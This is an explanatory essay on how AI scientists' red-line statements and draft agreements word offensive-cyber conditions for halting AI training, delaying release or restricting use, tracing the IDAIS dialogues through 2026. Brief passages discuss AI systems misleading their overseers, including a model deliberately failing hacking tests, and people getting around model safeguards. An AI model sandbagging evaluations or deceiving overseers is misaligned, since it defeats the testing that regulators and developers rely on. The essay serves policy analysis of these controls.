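# How scientists' red-line statements and draft AI treaties word offensive cyber conditions for halting AI

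## What does a cyber condition for halting AI have to specify?

A cyber condition for halting AI is a rule under which someone must stop building, releasing or using an AI system because of the hacking it can do or has done. Proposals of this kind go back at least to May 2024, when a group of leading AI scientists urged governments to be ready to halt the development and deployment of AI "in response to worrying capabilities". They already saw rapid progress in hacking, among other fields, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

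The word "worrying" leaves almost every part of the condition undefined. Later texts are more specific, but some cover systems that attack with no human in charge, some cover the discovery of software flaws, and others cover damage to power grids and hospitals. They also differ on what should stop. Two people can therefore both support "a red line on hacking" and still disagree about how it applies to nearly every actual model.

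### Red lines, triggers and halts

A red line is meant as an absolute limit on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

A trigger is a stated finding about an AI system that sets off an agreed response, which need not be a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once defined a "capability threshold" as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model would need stronger safeguards (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Reaching that level did not by itself stop anything. If a red line has no trigger, there is no agreed response when a system crosses it.

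"Halt" is the most ambiguous of these words because it can apply to training, release or use. In a training halt, the developer stops building a model or training it further, so the dangerous skill never develops, at least at that company. A halt to release keeps a finished model from the wider public, either permanently or, in a release delay, while testers examine it or defenders repair their systems. Anthropic restricted public access to its Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. A withheld model can still run on the company's computers, where staff can use it and spies can try to steal it. A halt to use prohibits certain users or purposes after a model has been released. Computer Weekly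 reported that by June 2026 the US government had barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds.

An agreement can provide for halting AI without specifying what would trigger a halt. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026. In it, developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The declaration mentions dangerous misuse in the cyber domain, but it does not specify any finding about hacking that would oblige anyone to shut down a model.

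### How a cyberattack works

An attack on a computer system takes several steps, and an AI system may be good at one and very bad at the next. Suppose the target is a hospital. The attacker first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, perhaps in the program that lets doctors log in from home. If the program's maker has not yet had time to issue a fix, the flaw is called a zero-day. The attacker then writes an exploit, a method or program that turns the flaw into access, and runs it to get in. The first computer reached is rarely the one that matters, so the attacker collects passwords and moves from computer to computer, which is called lateral movement. The damage comes last, when the attacker steals patient records, scrambles files for ransom or disables equipment.

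The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) throughout cyberattacks, from scouting a target to removing its data.

Defenders need much of the same skill, because the hospital's own security team wants to find the flaw before an attacker does. In June 2026 the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance warned that the most advanced AI models would transform both offence and defence in months rather than years. Its statement also urged defenders to use AI to identify weaknesses sooner, Satter (2026) reported. According to The Record, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has also argued that AI tools could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses, and could help defenders who adopt them well detect and respond to attacks.

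Writing exploits does not prove bad intent either, because a working exploit is the usual evidence that a flaw is real, and companies pay testers to break into their own networks. Testers differ from thieves in having permission. One of the sample red lines in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* is "No breaking into computer systems", and the explanation beneath it makes the ban depend on whether the break-in is "unauthorized". This criterion works for judging an act but works badly for judging a model, because permission depends on the situation. A laboratory test can show that a model is able to break in, but it can hardly show that the model will do so only with permission.

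### The parts of a complete condition

A complete condition has seven parts: who acts (a human with AI help, or the AI alone), which ability, against which target, how much harm, at which stage of the model's life, who decides, and what follows. Here is an invented sentence that has all of them:

> If the regulator finds during training that a model can, without human direction, carry out an attack that shuts down a power grid for a day, the developer must stop training it.

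Each row of the table changes one part and leaves the others alone.

| Part | Original wording | Changed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "without human direction" | "with or without human direction" | Adds models that can only help a human attacker along |
| Ability | "carry out an attack" | "find the flaws needed for an attack" | Adds the tool that the grid's own engineers use to find flaws and fix them |
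| Target | "a power grid" | "an office network" | Stops training much sooner, since most offices have weaker defences |
| Harm | "shuts down … for a day" | "gains access to" | Adds a model that can get in but cannot break anything |
| Stage | "during training" | "after training" | Leaves nothing to stop, so the response has to change as well |
| Who decides | "the regulator" | "the developer" | Gives the finding to the party that loses money by making it |
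| What follows | "must stop training it" | "may not release it until the grid's operators have fixed the flaws" | Turns a training halt into a release delay |

A statement can name a cyber danger without setting a condition for halting AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed expert session in London in December 2025, where participants said the unacceptable cyber risks included AI systems that discover and exploit zero-days faster than defenders can cope. Neither of the two red lines they discussed under the cyber heading covers zero-days. One would ban the deployment of models able to communicate in hidden code, and the other would limit AI access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Participants did suggest capability thresholds that would justify slowing or stopping development, but they did so under loss of human control, and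 the thresholds were "yet to be defined".

Of the seven parts, "who acts" can be hard to specify because real attacks mix people and machines. Just Security describes two examples. In an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a China-linked group used Claude with minimal human input. In a month-long operation that began that December, attackers assisted by Claude took large amounts of data from several Mexican government agencies. A ban on autonomous attacks, meaning attacks that an AI system carries out without a human directing the steps, would arguably cover the espionage case, although people still gave some input. It would probably miss the Mexican case, since "assisted" suggests that people were directing the attack. To cover that case, a drafter needs the idea of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Uplift is harder to measure than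 autonomy because it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

A condition also has to settle how exactly to define the target and the harm. Many texts use the term critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure endangers the public, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Others rely on adjectives like "serious". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a red line must be precise enough to test. It suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area in between. Policymakers, regulators and experts would draw the line. Developers would then have to prove that their systems don't cross it by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

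A precise condition can miss a dangerous model. One that could black out the grid for twenty hours would pass the invented test above. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. The participant was talking about AI systems that speed up AI research, but the same problem applies to hacking.

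### Capability, use and harm conditions

Some conditions depend on what a system is able to do, some on what people do with it, and some on the damage.

A model meets a capability condition when it is able to do something, whether or not it has ever done it. Scientists from China and the West chose this form in Beijing in March 2024: under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should "be able to" carry out seriously costly cyberattacks autonomously. (IDAIS stands for International Dialogues on AI Safety.)

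A use condition is met when a person or organisation uses or releases a system in a forbidden way. One proposal for the United States and China in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* would require human control over consequential cyberattacks. A state could comply while owning a system capable of attacking on its own, as long as a person stayed in charge of it.

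A harm condition depends on the size or kind of damage. Lawfare describes seven "red flags" for judging states' cyber operations. The first is physical harm, injury or death, and the paper that proposes the flags lists no operation that has met it. A great deal of hacking could occur without triggering a halt tied to such harm.

The Beijing red line belongs to two of these types because it combines an ability with a measure of loss. A condition can also depend on a forecast of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two developers' cyber thresholds and finds that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional severe harm to expect. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

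Whether a condition covers an ability, a use or an actual loss largely determines when anyone may intervene. Testers can check for an ability before release, whereas a forbidden use or an actual loss has to happen first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It found prohibitions on what people do with a system nearly four times as often as prohibitions on what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

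Campaigners often sort red lines differently, into uses and "behaviours", but behaviour is not quite the same as capability. In the World Economic Forum article, behaviours are actions that an AI system must not take even to fulfil a human request. A model that knows how to attack a power grid but always refuses to do so would trigger a capability condition straight away, but would trigger a behavioural one only after someone got past its refusals. Signatories of the Paris declaration acknowledge the risk of people removing or getting around a model's safeguards, which is a particular concern for models that anyone can download and alter. The Global Call blurs the difference between behaviour and capability by describing behaviours as "what the AI systems can do".

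### Who writes these texts

Scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS issue joint statements. Campaigns such as the Global Call, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, collect signatures and lobby diplomats. Treaty drafters write model legal text for states to adopt. None of these groups can bind anyone, however firm the wording, so their proposals take effect only if a company or government adopts them.

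Companies can bind themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that some have published safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger measures such as pauses in deployment. However, a company can rewrite its own framework. Governments can pass laws that developers must obey, but much of what they have produced is not binding. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

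## What did the scientists' dialogues of 2023 to 2025 forbid?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings where scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and the West, write joint statements about the most serious risks from AI. Four took place between 2023 and 2025. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced a red line on cyberattacks, and the Venice meeting that September produced a procedure that could stop a developer from training a model further. No sentence in either statement connects the two, so a cyber condition for halting training has to be pieced together from both.

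### Who took part

Four computer scientists founded the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a history of the meetings on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI.

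Some signatories work outside academia. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. However, an employee's signature isn't a promise by the company, and no part of the statements makes it one.

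On the second day in Beijing, the founders presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who reportedly "expressed enthusiasm". Zhang later said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements when writing policy, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the press release for the Venice meeting. His remark is weak evidence of influence because he is a founder of the dialogues. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that a fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt directly with AI-enabled attacks.

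### Oxford: a shutdown rule without a list

The first statement does not mention cyberattacks. Its nineteen signatories worried about misinformation, about terrorists getting help with weapons of mass destruction, and about AI systems escaping human control. The closest they came to hacking was a request for independent audits of developers' "information security", which concerns how well a company guards its own systems. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.)

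The Oxford group asked for a harsher response than any of the later meetings did. It called for the "immediate termination" of any system that crossed a red line, including every copy, through a rapid and safe shutdown procedure. It also said developers should show regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training.

In October 2023, the scientists agreed on a response and on when to check, but they had not yet listed the red lines to check for.

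The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly on what happens during training. In English, developers "should" demonstrate safety to regulators' satisfaction, while in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval. The Chinese wording reads more like a licence, under which a developer who fails to persuade the regulator has no permission to continue, whereas the English wording doesn't specify a consequence. Russell was blunter in the press release, where he said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." That was his own interpretation, and the signed text contains nothing so categorical.

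### The Beijing cyber line, phrase by phrase

Five months later, IDAIS listed five red lines in its Beijing statement, on self-replication or self-improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and said they would add to it. The fourth red line rules out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

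The words "able to" make this a capability condition, so a model can cross the line while sitting unused on a company's servers. Under the power-seeking line on the same list, no system should "take actions" to gain undue power, so a system crosses that line only by doing something. The cyber line has no exception for armies, intelligence agencies or security firms. Read literally, it would forbid a state from owning an autonomous cyberweapon of this strength, even if the state never used it.

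The signatories didn't settle whether testers should judge a model with its safeguards switched on. A developer can comply by training the model to refuse if the safeguards stay on during testing, but has to avoid creating offensive cyber skills at all if testers switch them off.

The statement does not define "autonomously". A person is nearly always involved in an attack, if only to pick the victim and pay for the computers. If that counts as human direction, hardly any attack is autonomous. If only step-by-step direction counts, an attack is autonomous even when a person starts it with a single instruction. The second reading fits the document better. Under the replication line, no system should copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", but the cyber line has no exception for human approval. The omission suggests that an attack can be autonomous even when a person wanted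 it.

The word "execute" limits what the Beijing line covers. A model could be excellent at finding flaws and writing exploits but useless at the later steps of an attack. It would not cross the line, however many zero-days it found, because it would not have executed an attack. This permits a tool that defenders want, but it also means the line does not restrict vulnerability discovery itself.

The harm test is "serious financial losses", with no amount specified. A million-dollar loss could close a small clinic but have little effect on a large bank. It is also unclear whose losses count, and so whether ten thousand small thefts would together qualify as serious.

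Measuring harm in money causes a further problem when the condition is about ability. Testers run a model against a practice network, where nobody loses anything, so to apply the Beijing line they have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real victim. That depends on the victim's backups, its insurance and how quickly its staff notice. The harm test presumably exists to keep trivial hacks out, and it does, but two testers could watch the same successful break-in and reach opposite verdicts because they estimated the damage differently.

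The phrase "or equivalent harm" extends the red line beyond financial losses. A long power cut or deaths in a hospital would surely qualify. The signatories didn't say how to compare such harms with financial losses, and they didn't mention critical infrastructure.

The press release for the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, words this line more loosely, as a ban on developing systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction and conducting cyberattacks". This version omits both the autonomy condition and the harm test, and "enable" would also cover a model that merely helps a person to hack. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for Noema magazine (Gardels, 2024), puts almost the same gloss in square brackets inside the later Venice text. A reader of either would think that the scientists had called for a much broader ban than the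 one they signed.

### How the weapons line differs

The line on weapons of mass destruction sits directly above the cyber line in the Beijing statement, but it has a different structure.

| | Cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The AI system, autonomously | Human "actors" with the system's help |
| What the system contributes | It carries out the attack | It would "substantially increase" people's ability to design a weapon |
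| Harm required | Serious financial losses or the equivalent | None |
| Existing law to lean on | None named | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |

The weapons line forbids uplift, meaning help that makes people more capable of causing harm, but the cyber line does not. Suppose a gang of mediocre criminals asks a model for help. The model finds an unknown flaw in some payment software, writes the exploit and explains how to use it. The criminals run it themselves, checking back with the model when they get stuck, and steal fifty million dollars. The loss is serious, and they could not have managed it alone, but the model has not crossed the Beijing cyber line because people directed the attack. If the same model gave comparable help to people designing a nerve agent, it would cross the weapons line even before they began making it.

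So the cyber red line does not forbid AI that helps a human attacker, which is a large omission. A model is likely to be useful to a criminal well before it can run a whole attack unaided, since the criminal can do any steps the model can't.

In one respect, though, the cyber line is stricter than the weapons line. Whether a model increases anyone's ability to design a weapon depends on who can use it and what it will answer, so a developer could plausibly satisfy the weapons line by withholding the model or giving it effective safeguards. Withholding a model doesn't make it any less able to carry out a cyberattack. Read literally, the cyber line forbids even a model withheld from the public, so the developer would have to remove the ability or stop training before it appears.

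The fifth red line also applies to hacking. No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four. A model that reliably failed its hacking tests on purpose would therefore cross this line, whatever its real skill. Any capability condition needs something like this, because a test is of little use if the system can choose to fail it.

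### What the Beijing signatories wanted done

The signatories asked governments to start immediately with registration. Developers would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of either capability or compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Because training runs would be registered, a government would hear about a powerful model before it was finished. It would also gain "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which apply to models that already exist. The signatories did not describe a lever for interrupting a training run.

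Next, they wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is hard to do for hacking, because a failed break-in may only show that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. The signatories seem to have anticipated this difficulty, since they wanted workable tests for every red line before there was a "meaningful risk" of any system crossing one. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

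Countries would enforce the red lines through trade. Each country would adopt rules that met a common global standard, an international audit would check those rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories expected this to effectively prevent "development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines.

The word "development" means that the Beijing group wanted more than a ban on release. But the scheme would halt a training run only indirectly. It penalizes a country whose laws are too weak and relies on that country to pass a law that stops the developer. The statement gives nobody the job of telling a company to stop because of a particular test result. It also leaves out the Oxford group's earlier shutdown procedure, which would have dealt with a system that had already crossed a red line.

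### The 2024 paper in *Science*

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue and just before an AI summit in Seoul, Bengio and 24 other scientists published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. Its call for governments to be ready to halt AI, which opened the discussion above, is more direct than the Beijing statement because the halt applies to development as well as deployment, and governments would impose it.

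The paper's condition for a halt is much weaker. It requires only "worrying capabilities", which presumably include hacking, but it doesn't specify a level of hacking skill or a kind of attack that would justify stopping. The paper does mention rapid progress in hacking, as the University of Oxford reported, but as a separate observation. Its proposal on hacking is therefore vaguer than the earlier Beijing red line, even though Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, said at the time that governments needed to move on from "vague proposals".

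### Venice: stopping until experts approve

The third dialogue, in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers cyberattacks only by reference, without mentioning them. It says developers "must" demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement.

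The procedure works in steps:

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line".
2. Developers test their models regularly, and independent auditors check the results. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above a threshold, the developer has to submit a safety case. It also has to cover the company's internal incentives and who is accountable for what.
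4. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".
5. After release, monitoring continues. Automatic checks would shut the model down safely if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

Here is an invented example of how the fourth step might work for hacking. The red line is the one from Beijing, and the early-warning threshold is a model that can break into a practice copy of a bank's network but needs a person's help at two points. Halfway through training, the developer tests a saved copy of its model, which crosses that threshold, so training stops. The developer must then persuade outside experts that the finished model will not be able to rob a bank unaided, perhaps by showing that the developer has found a way to suppress the skill. Training resumes only if the experts agree.

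Of the texts from these years, this one comes closest to a conditional training halt. A finding about the model triggers the stop, and that finding can come before the model reaches the red line, while some dangerous training can still be prevented. The developer must stop by default but has a defined way to restart. The Oxford signatories had wanted developers to satisfy regulators during training, but they gave the regulators no cyber line to apply. The Beijing group wrote a cyber line but included no mechanism for stopping.

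Early-warning thresholds can also cover abilities that the narrow Beijing wording leaves out, because a threshold only has to show that a model is getting close to a red line. Experts could treat a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, or the help it gives to human attackers, as a warning sign even though the red line forbids neither. A model that crossed the threshold on either ground would not be illegal, and its developer would only have to give the experts an explanation before going further. This suits the skill of finding vulnerabilities better than an outright ban, because defenders need that skill as much as attackers do.

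The signatories committed only weakly to requiring approval before further training. In their statement, developers "must" demonstrate safety and states "should" mandate testing, but states only "could" require this approval, which appears only once. The statement's summary of its framework places the safety case "prior to deploying" a model, and the press release repeats that version. A government that followed the summary would control the release of models but not their training.

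The experts' standard for approval is also unsettled. In the statement, a safety case is a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. In the version Gardels printed, the developer has to show "a low probability of harm" in a transparent and explainable way. The second version accepts some risk, and someone would have to decide how much. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious cyberattack could seem low for a model with one user but high for a model with a hundred million.

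Two other parts of the Venice plan could lead to a halt. For emergency preparedness, national AI safety authorities would agree on "tripwires" and contingency plans, and an international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of such measures. The signatories did not define a tripwire or mention hacking in connection with it, so experts would have to decide later whether a cyber finding should count. The plan's long-term aim is an international regime "to prevent the development of models" that could pose global catastrophic risks. The wording on development is firm, but the threshold for harm is far higher than Beijing's. A model that could cause serious financial losses at a few banks would cross Beijing's cyber red line without posing a global catastrophic risk.

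The group also wanted research into ways for states to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. It mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. A training halt depends on such checks more than a release delay does, because outsiders can see whether a company has put a model on sale but can't easily see a training run inside a data centre. A state that pauses its own developers will want to know that its rivals have paused too.

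### Shanghai: from abilities to actions

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and its subject was deception. The signatories warned that some existing AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety assurance from developers, for red lines that the world can verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Neither FAR.AI's history of the meetings nor Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) mentions cyberattacks in its account of the statement, though a summary can leave things out. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the text.)

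The Shanghai red lines also have a different form. FAR.AI describes them as limits on "actions AI must never take", and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". The Beijing cyber line was about what a system is able to do. A Shanghai-style version would forbid the attack but not the ability to carry it out, so a model fully capable of stealing all of a bank's money would comply until it tried. Developers would find that much easier to accept, but it would also remove the best reason for halting training, which is to stop before the dangerous skill appears.

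That same month, however, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets both red lines and early-warning indicators for "cyberoffense". The Venice group had proposed this two-level design ten months earlier. A companion report checked 18 leading models against the framework's red lines and indicators.

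## Why did scientists in 2026 ask for delayed release and containment?

The Beijing signatories tried in 2024 to rule out a dangerous hacking ability before AI systems had it. By April 2026 Anthropic had built a model with much of that ability and was choosing who could use it. Scientists who met in London that month asked governments and developers to delay the release of such models. In October another group asked companies to keep such models disconnected from the internet, at least at first, but neither group asked anyone to stop training them.

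### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

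The bigger change was in the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

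Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't easily leave out the hacking skill and keep the others, so a training halt aimed at hacking would also have to stop a model from getting better at programming.

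These are a company's findings about its own product, but British government testers reached a similar view. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders on 15 April that the country's AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that the abilities of leading models were doubling every four months, down from its previous estimate of eight. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* puts the institute's February estimate at 4.7 months. It adds that Mythos Preview had exceeded even that pace, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The ministers asked companies to keep their software updated and rehearse for an attack, but did not ask anyone to withhold a model.

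Anthropic withheld the model anyway. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". A commenter on the post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, on the forum LessWrong, quoted Anthropic as saying that its own safety framework had not required the decision.

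Anthropic wanted to sell models as capable as Mythos widely, though not necessarily Mythos itself, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It later released a more capable successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners.

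### What the London signatories asked for

The fifth IDAIS meeting opened at the Royal Society in London ten days after the Mythos announcement, and ran from 17 to 19 April. The full statement, in English and Chinese, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). (AIR is the Tsinghua institute whose founding dean is Ya-Qin Zhang.)

The Beijing list put weapons of mass destruction before cyberattacks, but the London signatories reversed the order. They called AI-enabled cyberattacks "an imminent threat" and described biological misuse as the same pattern "on a slower timeline". They predicted that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". A footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities.

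The forecast will be hard to score because the signatories didn't specify which capabilities they meant by "certain". Elsewhere in the statement they mention attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, the electrical grid, financial markets or air traffic control. Their main evidence is that AI systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is Anthropic's finding in nearly the same words, though they don't name the company. The untrained engineers who got a working exploit overnight are probably the best support for the forecast. But an exploit is only one step of an attack, and those engineers had no live network to break into and no defenders to avoid. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported in August that someone had attacked US water systems with a script that an AI system had apparently written. The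 attack fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the report doesn't identify the attackers or how skilled they were.

The signatories listed six priorities for dealing with cyberattacks. Four concern defence: hardening critical infrastructure, building governments' capacity to test models, sharing information about threats and replacing old software. Another is controlling access, for example by checking the identity of people who use the most capable models. The remaining one is a cyber condition. The signatories want governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds that "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and to codify them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

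This is the first IDAIS text to attach a response directly to a finding about hacking. The Venice statement covered cyberattacks only by referring back to the Beijing one. But the signatories left the thresholds for later, and which models would be delayed depends heavily on that choice. If the threshold were the ability to find serious flaws, the condition would have delayed Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at this and which Anthropic was already selling before anyone was alarmed. If it were the ability to turn flaws into working exploits reliably, the condition would cover Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6.

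The order of events is also puzzling, because crossing the threshold triggers the testing, but a developer normally needs to test a model to learn that it has crossed a threshold. The signatories presumably meant that the developer would do a first check and a fuller examination would follow. If so, the fuller examination depends on the first check, which they didn't assign to anyone.

"Legal compact" is also vague. It could mean a treaty between states or a contract between a government and a developer. The Chinese version uses an ordinary word for a contract. A contract would suit the idea of governments and developers setting thresholds together, but it would bind only the developers who signed it.

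The signatories also did not say how long a delay should last or who could end it. They called delays "not necessarily permanent" and said the time is for evaluating risks and repairing flaws. That wording allows a delay that never ends, which would amount to a ban on release. During a delay, the developer may still keep the finished model, run it internally and start training the next one. The statement does not set any level of cyber capability at which training should stop.

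The signatories did propose a measure that applies before training, but only for biology. They wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, to remove high-consequence biological knowledge from the training data. They didn't explain why they proposed nothing similar for hacking, but the account by Carlini and colleagues suggests a reason. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without much harm to the model's other skills, but a model learns to hack from ordinary code, which it also needs for programming.

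### From a forbidden ability to a managed release

The Beijing line rules out any system able to carry out a seriously costly cyberattack on its own, while the London proposal allows such a system and covers who gets it first and when everyone else does. A developer in Anthropic's position in April 2026 could have satisfied the London signatories by doing roughly what Anthropic did, provided that a legal agreement also required it to. If the model was capable enough to cross the Beijing line, withholding it would not have been enough to comply with that line.

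The London signatories also focused on an attacker the Beijing line did not cover, the criminal who attacks with a model's help. They worried that AI lowers "the floor for who can cause harm" and raises the ceiling on how much harm anyone can cause, which describes uplift. Their thresholds could therefore cover a model that helps criminals but could not carry out an attack alone.

The London statement is broader in that respect, but it is about non-state actors, which the Chinese footnote defines as actors without government authorisation. The Beijing line had no exception for governments. If a national intelligence agency used a withheld model to attack another country, that would fall outside the threat the London signatories described, although their thresholds could still delay the model's release to everyone else.

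This doesn't show that the scientists had abandoned the Beijing line, since they could want both a prohibition in principle and a delay by next month. They neither repeated nor withdrew the line, and they mentioned "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems" as a future danger. The four founders attended both meetings.

### Why a delay and not a halt

One of the signatories' two reasons for a delay was that defenders need time with the model. They said developers should provide "early access to validated defenders" so that defenders can repair flaws before wider deployment. This reason also counts against halting training, because an unfinished model can't help anyone find flaws, though the signatories did not draw that conclusion.

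The other reason is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can switch off the service or tighten the safeguards after something goes wrong, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model itself. So the signatories considered delays "particularly important" for open-weight releases. But a delay helps only if defenders use the time well, since the release is still irreversible, and if a model can keep finding new flaws, it isn't obvious when they would have done enough.

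The scientists may also have asked for delayed release and containment because AI systems already had the offensive cyber abilities in question. The statement's signatories wrote that leading systems could already do this work and that "some damage is now likely" because preparation had lagged. That it was therefore too late to ask for a ban is an inference, and only a partly convincing one. Once a model exists, there is good reason to stop asking developers never to build one like it, but a training halt could still have prevented the next, more dangerous model. That model was presumably the greater worry, since abilities were doubling every few months.

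How AI systems acquire hacking skill probably explains more of the choice. If that skill comes with general programming ability, a halt would deprive companies and governments of the product they most want, and defenders of their best new tool. A delay would cost companies some months of sales. Scientists who needed signatures from both China and the West, and who wanted governments to act within a year, had good reason to ask for the less disruptive measure. They also had a working example, because Anthropic had just combined a restricted release with early access for defenders. Given the timing, it is reasonable to guess that this example influenced the drafting.

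Delaying a model's release gives defenders a head start on that generation of models, but they will need another for the next. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully fixed fewer than one percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic planned to publish the details of each flaw no later than 135 days (about four and a half months) after reporting it. If the British estimate of a four-month doubling time holds, the best models would be twice as capable by the end of that period. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they warned that the period before then "may be tumultuous".

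### October: keeping models disconnected

Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse by its users, but does little if the model causes trouble while its developer is still testing it. This happened repeatedly in the summer of 2026.

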